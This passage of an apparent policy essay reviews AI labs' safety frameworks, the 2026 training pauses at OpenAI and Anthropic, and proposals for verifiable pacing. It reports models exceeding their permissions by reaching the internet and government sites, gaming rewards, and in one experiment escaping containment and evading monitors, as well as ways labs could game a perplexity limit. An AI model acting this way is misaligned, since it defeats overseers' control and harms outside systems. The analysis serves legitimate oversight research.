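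The companies have done better at publishing safety frameworks than at making them strict. Williams and Freund count twelve companies with a framework, including Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and almost none of the companies had specified the level of AI ability at which they would pause development. The scores apply only to the documents, and a lab could act more cautiously than its framework requires. But if a company has not said when it would pause, it is hard to show that it has broken its promise to do so.

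Anthropic's present policy is difficult to reconcile with the Seoul promise. The company now accepts that it might judge the risk from AI systems like its own to be high and continue anyway, partly because rivals pose similar risks. The Seoul text let each company set its own limits, so Anthropic could argue that a limit may take rivals' actions into account, although in 2023 it told the public that a limit may not do this.

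## The training pauses of 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 tested Karnofsky's prediction that no safety policy would make a leading AI company pause alone or slow down significantly. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and restricted work on a new model, citing its safety framework. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to pause its most capable models, then disclosed at the end of August that it had stopped some of its training too.

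In July both companies disclosed that their models had reached outside systems without permission during testing. Most of the pauses followed from these incidents, but Anthropic had also paused work in the spring, before it knew of any of them.

| Start | What the lab did | How long it lasted | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic undid part of an RL run | Three days of training lost | The model was gaming its rewards |
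| April | Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments | About a month | Too many flawed environments |
| April | Anthropic moved staff to security work | Until early summer for most teams | Defences falling behind |
| 23 July | Anthropic stopped cybersecurity evaluations | Over by 31 August | Signs of unauthorised access |
| After the July incidents | Anthropic paused higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Time to build monitoring |
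| July | OpenAI paused RL training of models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face incident |
| By mid-August | OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Safeguards and evidence of alignment |
| 7 August | OpenAI stopped Astra work that missed new security controls | Varied by project | Possible Critical hacking ability |
| 25 September | OpenAI paused training of its latest models | About four weeks | New lapses by its agents |

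### Anthropic's interruptions in the spring

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes what the company had done before the incidents came to light. In February it discarded three days of RL training on Mythos Preview because the model had started reward hacking, or earning high scores without doing the task properly. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned one. It also earned a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

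Labs save copies of a model during training. Anthropic went back to a copy from before these habits had formed, changed the RL environments that had produced them, and resumed training from there. (An RL environment consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and the grader that scores the attempt.) Three days is a small loss, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to fix a model that puts too many caveats in its answers. Still, its staff caught the problem while it was easy to undo. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, they did not notice reward hacking until late in training.

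In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. It had been creating environments faster than it could check them, because a person had to rule on each one that software flagged as suspicious. Anthropic had also found that some runs had accidentally trained the model on its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. Labs try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

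During the freeze, Anthropic rebuilt the software behind the environments and flagged more than 10% of those in use, for faults ranging from tasks the model could cheat on to tasks that didn't work. It put them back only after repairing them. The freeze applied to changes, so training could presumably continue in the environments that had passed. The review missed some faults, partly because reviewers dismissed real warnings as false alarms.

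The company's security drive, also in April, involved far more of its staff. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and rotated some researchers out of pre-training and RL. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers were away for two months on average, Anthropic gave up about 25 engineer-years of other work. Most of that was product work, and Anthropic does not say how much research it lost.

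### OpenAI stops part of its training

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. It immediately stopped research-cluster runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, and then decided project by project what could resume.

OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it tested its research environments for weaknesses and extended its monitoring. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the pause. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety. The company's other research and product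 work continued.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after its own tests, it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the July incident. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Many of these projects were still paused on 18 August. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to new environments with these controls first, so the restriction had interrupted some alignment research too.

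OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer so that it could first use smaller runs to study how the models behaved and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on 28 August, so the delay lasted about five weeks if it began around the time of the July disclosure. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental runs.

That day OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it had rated so highly. This rating should trigger the halt in OpenAI's safety framework, but the company had been writing and installing the required safeguards since early August and had resumed the large run four days before publishing the rating, so the rating did not stop any work. To its credit, OpenAI had acted earlier than its rule strictly required, when it only suspected that the model might be Critical. But even then it had not halted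 all of Astra's development.

OpenAI also published some evidence of Astra's behaviour before releasing it. One test gave models very hard or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56% of tests when running without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. In another test, an automatic reviewer blocked an action the model tried to take, and Astra never tried to get round the block.

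This is a large improvement, but a score of zero doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that behaved well in 300 independent tests could still misbehave about 1% of the time, and labs run some tests thousands of times. OpenAI had also based the cheating test on an incident it already understood, so a good result is weaker evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen.

OpenAI said the stricter standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Forlini that the computing power used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which excludes the cost of delayed training. The new monitoring may cost more, because it adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run a model. If running the model accounts for half the computing power in an RL run, monitoring adds 10% to the total, which over a year would equal about five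 weeks of training.

### Anthropic's mid-August position

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began the search on 23 July and stopped all such evaluations that day after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. It soon resumed its internal evaluations. By the end of August it had also resumed the external ones, under new rules about isolating the test environment, telling the model what is off limits, and monitoring it in real time.

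Stopping these evaluations made sense, but it did not pause work on more capable models. The evaluations measure how dangerous a model is, so a long interruption could even leave a lab knowing less about a model its researchers were already using.

Anthropic's pause in RL training bears more directly on self-improvement. For several weeks the company paused training of its unreleased models in higher-risk RL environments. It used the time to build a classifier that detects escape attempts, designed so that training would not encourage the model to evade it. By 31 August most of the RL had resumed, but some environments were still paused pending human review, and others pending a better version of the classifier.

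Yet Axios reports that in its Risk Report of 14 August, Anthropic took the position that no pause on its most capable models would be necessary as long as it followed the safeguards it had described. In the same report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents. Anthropic gives no dates for the RL pause, but if it started in late July and lasted several weeks, it was still in force when the report came out or had only just ended.

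The two positions are compatible, because a company can stop training a model in certain environments without pausing all of the model's training. Anthropic says in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the pauses gave it time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. But for two weeks the public had a misleading picture of how the labs differed. An analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios that Anthropic would most likely reach AGI first if it alone did not pause. OpenAI could have used that prediction as a reason to resume early, even though Anthropic had quietly stopped some of its own training.

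### After the restarts

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In a later, fuller assessment, it found that the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. Its original search had also missed an incident from January 2026. After finding that incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

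The assessment found that, among the new safeguards, the monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A newer set of monitors, which read a model's chain of thought afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitors to treat it as having no real stakes. This is worrying for any lab that relies on reading its models' reasoning, as OpenAI partly does.

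Anthropic had improved its containment more than its models. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in such tests about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so the figure may overstate the danger. Even so, Anthropic had not yet trained the behaviour out of its models, and it evidently resumed training because it could contain and monitor them better.

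OpenAI paused training again on 25 September, four weeks after restarting its large run. The pause covered its latest models and came hours after the company disclosed that it was reviewing several cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also expected to have to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged.

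The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a more recent cause for the pause. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had described controls in August that were designed to stop a single compromised program from reaching the internet by itself, so those controls were either incomplete or not yet in place everywhere.

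KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed RL training and internal use of its most advanced models, after tightening security and banning internet access during frontier training. A complete ban is simpler and probably safer than the August arrangement, which raises the question of why OpenAI did not impose one after the first pause.

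Between the two announcements, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. It said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) reports that internal tests had raised concerns about both safety and alignment. The test results apparently outweighed a commercial plan, though a cancelled release is weak evidence of what a lab will do with a model internally.

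### No known pause at Google DeepMind

No comparable training pause at Google DeepMind is publicly known. Google had its own incident, in which its Gemini model broke into three companies during a test. It disclosed this in September, later than most of its rivals, as Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, missed that date and another in mid-July, and had still not released the model at the start of August. But Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout* (2026) presents the delay as a sign of trouble inside DeepMind, not as caution, and Google claimed to have begun training Gemini 4 in the meantime. DeepMind may have paused some work privately, as Anthropic did for several weeks, but if so, it has given the public no way to know.

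### How much restraint the labs showed

OpenAI's hold on its largest RL run comes closest to a delay made for safety reasons that substantially slowed a lab's work. The company had planned the run and later carried it out, so the run would almost certainly have happened sooner without the hold. It was for future versions of Astra, so the delay probably set back OpenAI's next models. OpenAI kept the run on hold after smaller training had resumed, so the company was doing more than repairing the damage from July.

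OpenAI's account of the hold changed. On 18 August it said it was waiting for more evidence of alignment. On 1 September it attributed the restart to new safety and security requirements for the training environment. The alignment results it published that day concerned the version of Astra it was about to release. Outsiders can't tell whether the smaller runs produced the evidence OpenAI had been waiting for.

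The two-week pause is weaker evidence that alignment commitments would delay self-improvement experiments. OpenAI's agents had compromised its own research systems, and even a company that cared only about its property would have had to shut those systems down and repair them. The restriction on Astra is better evidence, since OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release because of a forecast of harm.

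Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes their motives even harder to judge. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observes that they seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers would leave. A short, publicly announced pause serves both aims. Anthropic did not disclose its RL pause until the end of August, which makes publicity a less likely motive. But Anthropic has not said how much of its training it stopped, so the cost is unknown. The pause probably falls short of the extended and costly one that thezvi said would make him admit he was wrong.

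The 2026 pauses support a weaker version of Karnofsky's prediction. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because of a safety framework, and it did so before any rival had announced a pause. But it had just suffered the worst security breach in its history, and it continued most of its research.

### What alignment research contributed

Anthropic intervened in February and April because of its alignment research. Staff could roll back Mythos Preview only because they were looking for reward hacking and recognised it. Anthropic has since tested how much this work matters by deliberately training a model in 80 real RL environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring. The company's released models did nothing as severe.

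The experiment probably exaggerates what would have happened without the April freeze, since a normal run has a much lower concentration of flawed environments. But it supports the view that careless RL training can make a model dangerous, which gives researchers a reason to ask for a delay before anything goes wrong.

In the summer, researchers had more influence on the conditions for restarting than on the decision to stop. OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and to apply its main alignment methods at more stages of its most advanced runs. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources towards safety, including, according to Axios, computing power for studying how its models reason and act. This was a change from 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI's superalignment team had struggled to get computing power,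 though OpenAI did not say how much it had added.

Most of the conditions for restarting nevertheless concerned security. Engineers can verify within weeks that a cluster is cut off from the internet, but nobody has an equally reliable check that a model is aligned. A lab under pressure to resume will prefer conditions it knows how to meet. Meeting them can leave other problems unsolved, as Anthropic's 30% result shows.

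Better isolation would also do little about some dangers of a self-improvement experiment. A model with no internet access could still train a successor with worse goals, or make a subtle mistake in research that later models build on.

### Whether self-improvement stopped anything

None of these pauses began because a lab had concluded that AI was automating too much of its research. Anthropic judged in August that its models were below the automated research threshold. OpenAI restricted Astra because of its hacking ability. The closest OpenAI came to citing research automation was a remark in its 18 August statement that "rapid progress in our internal research" had made its work on safeguards more urgent.

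Anthropic's measures in April were closer to a response to self-improvement. It began the security drive partly because its use of autonomous agents had outgrown its controls and monitoring. It froze its RL environments because it was producing them faster than people could check them. Anthropic does not say how many of the environments Claude had written, but by May Claude was writing most of the company's code. If AI accounted for much of the increase in environments, Anthropic had paused to let human oversight catch up with AI-assisted research. A commitment to delay self-improvement would require roughly that, though Anthropic invoked no threshold when it paused.

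The summer pauses must also have slowed some AI-driven research as a side effect, because an agent that can't execute code can't run experiments. The effect seems to have been brief, since OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday dates from mid-August. The autumn pause may have slowed research more, because OpenAI apparently also suspended internal use of its most advanced models. Its researchers would have had to rely on weaker ones for about four weeks.

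Most of the pauses would probably not have happened without an incident. Anthropic examined its records only because OpenAI had disclosed a breach, and it stopped its evaluations when it found similar problems. OpenAI stopped its models from executing code immediately after the Hugging Face incident, and Altman said the incident had forced the training pause, although OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

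The restriction on Astra is harder to judge. Without the breach, OpenAI's tests would presumably still have produced the same warning in August, and its framework would still have required stronger safeguards. But the company was already rebuilding its security when the result arrived. In the week of the announcement, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", as Axios reports in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Restricting another model is much easier once a slowdown has begun, so without the breach OpenAI might have met the same rule with quicker, narrower precautions.

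Anthropic's three measures from the spring are the clearest exceptions, because the company took them before it knew of any intrusions by its models. They show that a lab can interrupt its own work in response to internal warnings. They also interfered least with training.

### How observers judged the pauses

Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when it fired Altman in 2023, saw the August pause as a good sign and a possible model for later ones. She argued that pacing means a lab gives itself "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard of safety, whether by choice or because it has to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. By this measure, a two-week pause could be long enough if the safeguards were ready when it ended. OpenAI's second pause suggests they were not ready, although its willingness to stop again also counts in its favour.

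Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom was more cautious, telling Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a lab to verify alignment internally. Altman had admitted that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". If a lab can't tell how serious such problems are, it will struggle to judge whether a pause has lasted long enough, and commercial pressure is likely to determine when the pause ends.

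Albergotti (2026) argued in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* that safety is part of the product, and that OpenAI had to fix its misbehaving agents because a company that sells unreliable ones won't last. This commercial motive fits the two-week pause well, since the pause covered RL training of models meant for release. But if labs slow down mainly to protect their products, they have less reason to delay a self-improvement experiment whose results no customer will use.

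Other critics thought a company's own decision to pause could not be enough. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, told Axios that people would need more than "a unilateral temporary pause" to stay in charge of their civilisation (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). He wanted governments to immediately stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems.

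Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the slowdowns a good first step. But he told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down", and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. His criticism applies least to the restriction on Astra, which followed a test result and a published framework. It applies fully to the other summer pauses, because no published rule determined when they would begin and the companies decided when they had done enough to resume.

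Roon, an online poster whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, wondered whether the pauses were a success for the open letter on pacing that staff at several labs had signed. He added, "Next time let's do it proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events."

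## Agreements, laws and outside checks that could enforce a delay

During the pauses of 2026, outsiders had to take each company's word that it had stopped and was ready to resume. Anthropic's offer to slow down if its rivals verifiably do the same cannot take effect until someone builds a way to verify a slowdown.

### What a reliable pause needs

A rival or a government can rely on a lab's pause only if everyone knows in advance what triggers it, such as a test score or a model escaping its sandbox, and inspectors can check that the work has stopped. The pause also needs a restart condition that the lab could fail to meet. Someone outside the lab has to judge whether that condition has been met, because a company that wants to resume will nearly always believe that it has.

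Anyone can check that a release has stopped by trying to use the model, but stopped research is much harder to verify because a cluster that drops one experiment goes on running others. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, other models took up most of the freed computing power, so an inspector watching the electricity meter would have noticed very little change. RL is also easy to mistake for ordinary business. Much of the computation in an RL run goes into having the model attempt tasks, and at the chip level this looks a lot like answering customers' questions.

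A self-improvement experiment can also be small. The nine agents in Anthropic's April study cost about $18,000 to run, which would be hard to notice in a large lab's accounts. And researchers can work out a better training method on a whiteboard during a pause, then test it the day the pause ends.

An inspector would need to see the lab's internal records of which jobs ran, what code they used and who launched them. Suppose the inspector examines a random 1% of all jobs. If the lab secretly runs 200 forbidden jobs, the inspector has an 87% chance of finding at least one. If the lab packs the same work into ten large jobs, the chance drops to about 10%, so the inspector would also have to look at every job above a certain size. Such checks could catch a sustained research programme but would probably miss a single modest experiment.

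The most practical step so far is Anthropic's plan, announced in September, to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company. They would have access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the share of research that AI performs. If the same organisations worked inside several labs, they could tell each lab that the others had stopped without revealing anyone's secrets. But Anthropic has not offered the evaluators the power to halt anything, and it could presumably end the arrangement.

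A pause covering several countries would need an agreement between them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of an example treaty centered on the United States and China. The treaty would limit the size of training runs and prohibit dangerous research, and inspectors would track AI chips and check how they were being used. Its drafters concede that verification could leak sensitive information and that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

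Chip tracking works best against very large training runs, because tens of thousands of chips are hard to hide. It works less well against research that makes training more efficient. Each efficiency gain also reduces the number of chips a forbidden run needs, so a treaty that didn't restrict research would become harder to enforce every year.

### The Pacing the Frontier statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called Pacing the Frontier, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress. They urged the US government to support an international effort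 to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

The statement is therefore specifically about self-improvement, which makes it more relevant here than most open letters on AI. The signers want the world to be able to slow down if necessary, but they do not say that slowing down is already necessary.

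A copy of the list saved on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz gives 1,224 a day later, and Willison (2026) quotes a count of 1,324 at the start of August. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that staff at Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies too, but Mowshowitz mentions no such endorsement from Google.

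Neither the signers nor the two companies promised to delay anything. The request to Washington set no threshold for slowing down and no deadline for developing the tools. A lab could endorse it and immediately start an unsupervised self-improvement experiment without contradicting it.

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists critics' main complaints about the labs' request for government to slow AI development: that the labs were seeking regulation that would protect them from competitors, signalling virtue, being naive about China, and asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. According to the newsletter, all of these complaints have some merit.

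The objection about China is the easiest to answer, because the signers asked for an international effort, and a distrustful rival would need tools for checking compliance. Whether the rules would protect leading labs from competitors depends on what they require. A limit on the most capable models would restrict those labs most at first, but it might also preserve their lead.

Most of the people who signed can't stop the work themselves, and a researcher who wants the company to slow down has few better options than asking in public. The executives can argue that pausing alone would only let someone else get ahead, which Axios describes as an emerging consensus among the labs. That is a weak reason to refuse a short delay to one experiment, and it is no reason to refuse inspection, because a lab that lets outsiders see how much of its research AI performs gives up some secrecy but doesn't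 have to slow down. Chief executives who wanted the tools could have offered their own companies as the first place to try them. Anthropic took a belated step in that direction seven or eight weeks later with its plan for embedded evaluators.

### Voluntary agreements with Washington

The US government already had some access to the labs' models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, added Google, Microsoft and xAI to the companies whose models it tests. The center had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It tests models before deployment, so its tests might delay a product, but a lab's own researchers may already have been using the model for months.

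In August, the government and the largest companies agreed on a further voluntary framework for frontier models at a White House meeting. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the text was not public. An unpublished agreement can't reassure rivals who haven't seen it, and journalists can't point out a breach.

President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed it. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summarises the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in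 *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Audits could still help if the auditors looked at internal research and published their findings. The accord may be more useful as a forum. Its signatories agreed to establish common standards, and Sam Altman cited that agreement in November when OpenAI proposed such a standard.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On 22 November Pachocki published a record of how well OpenAI's models had predicted text since GPT-3.5, and suggested that labs use this measure to set common limits. Labs would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Eight days later Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they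 want each lab to show it has sufficient safeguards before passing the next threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

The measure is perplexity. A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and, before each one, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next.

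If a model gives the four correct tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, its perplexity is the fourth root of 2 × 4 × 2 × 4, or about 2.8. This is equivalent, on average, to choosing among 2.8 equally likely options for each token. A better model that gives all four tokens a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.04 for the first model and 0.69 for the better one.

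OpenAI's real figures lie between these two. It tests its models on a fixed sample of internal code that it has kept out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss on this sample of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1, although the models' abilities changed greatly. As Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out, no one predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A lab that chose a limit today would therefore be guessing what models could do beyond it.

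It would also be hard to time a limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fit a line to OpenAI's 13 models and find that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A limit set 0.05 below the current loss would give a lab more than two years to prepare at the old rate, but under four months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden change comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small.

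Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. They say only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". A limit that can move is still a limit if someone other than OpenAI decides when it moves, so Downes is too harsh on the principle. But OpenAI has not named anyone else to decide, so for now Downes is close to right in practice.

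Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. Taken literally, this commitment goes further than anything in OpenAI's safety framework. But it includes no test for when control is at risk, and they wrote in the same essay that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

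### Kaplan's reply and other objections

Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to publish the same data, and it did so on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, shared its own loss curve and said he was eager to collaborate. He agreed that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he thought loss was a poor basis for a limit unless it was combined with other measures.

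Loss describes a model at the end of pre-training, before any RL, so it misses much of what makes a modern model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of overall ability. If 1.5 points is about a month of progress, as Mowshowitz estimated for Anthropic's version of such an index, the 22-point gap represents more than a year. Mowshowitz points to even stronger evidence in OpenAI's record, where loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 a little below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly every model OpenAI released until the start of 2026.

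Kaplan's larger worry is that labs that could not improve pre-training would put more computing power into RL instead, which may be the more dangerous way to make a model capable. Anthropic's trouble with flawed RL environments is a good reason to take this worry seriously.

The measure would also be easy to game. A lab would want its model to look worse than it is, whereas labs that cheat on tests usually want their models to look better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and no limit would stop it.

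A lab could also cheat more subtly, for example by making its model give one token in every thousand a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. This would add about 0.09 to the model's loss, enough to hide seven months of progress at the recent rate, while barely affecting its usefulness. Auditors who could read the training code and data would probably notice, and they could briefly retrain the model to see whether its score recovered. Without such auditors, the limit would depend on the companies' good faith. Changing how text is divided into tokens also alters the score, and it would be hard to prove that a lab had done this to cheat.

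The labs' curves can't currently be compared because each lab tests on its own code. This is the easiest problem to fix. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble a shared test set without much trouble.

They are more worried about progress that builds up while the limit holds. Researchers could keep discovering better training methods as long as they did not use them in a frontier run. A company that broke the limit, or trained a larger model after it was relaxed, could then use those methods to jump ahead very quickly. Thieves could also take the methods in the meantime. Self-improvement experiments produce this kind of knowledge. A lab could have its agents search for better algorithms on small models all year without training anything that crossed the limit.

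Larsen and colleagues also find it plausible that existing pre-trained models are already good enough for a lab to produce a superhuman AI researcher through further training alone. If so, a limit on perplexity would not prevent the development the labs say they most want to control, though it would slow some later developments.

They would still adopt it because an incomplete rule delays something, companies and auditors could improve it with experience, and agreeing on one number might make it easier to agree on others. They would prefer a version that also restricted research on algorithms, which would be far more relevant to self-improvement but far harder to verify. Adopting the incomplete rule seems right, provided the labs accept an outside judge from the start.

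### California, New York and Illinois

While the labs discussed voluntary limits, three states had made some of the labs' existing promises legally binding. The laws' sponsors called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight, and must explain how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively internally. Developers must also send summaries of their assessments of these internal risks to the state, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who warn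 the authorities about catastrophic dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

This covers more of a lab's internal work than any release rule does. But the company still writes the framework. If the framework calls for a halt at some threshold, ignoring it would be illegal, but if it only calls for a report, a report is enough. The company can also change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

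A lab's strictest promises may not be in the document that the law enforces. OpenAI explains its compliance with California's rules in its Frontier Governance Framework, but its promise to halt at the Critical level is in the separate Preparedness Framework. Anthropic likewise published a compliance framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so a lab could not safely claim to follow a voluntary policy it was breaking. It is much less clear whether the state could force the lab to follow that policy.

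When a company drafts its own rules, ambiguous wording can give it a defense against claims that it broke them, as an early dispute shows. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only for a model that could also act autonomously over long periods.

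New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like California's law, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that these developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The legislature originally passed a stronger bill that barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the removal of that ban before signing. Because the ban applied to deployment, it is doubtful that it would have delayed an experiment that never led to a product.

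Illinois's SB 315 is similar and starts on the same day, but it is also the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. An auditor who compared a lab's framework with its records could discover that the lab had skipped a required delay, and executives who expect an audit may be more careful beforehand. But the audit could come up to a year after the experiment.

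### The EU code of practice

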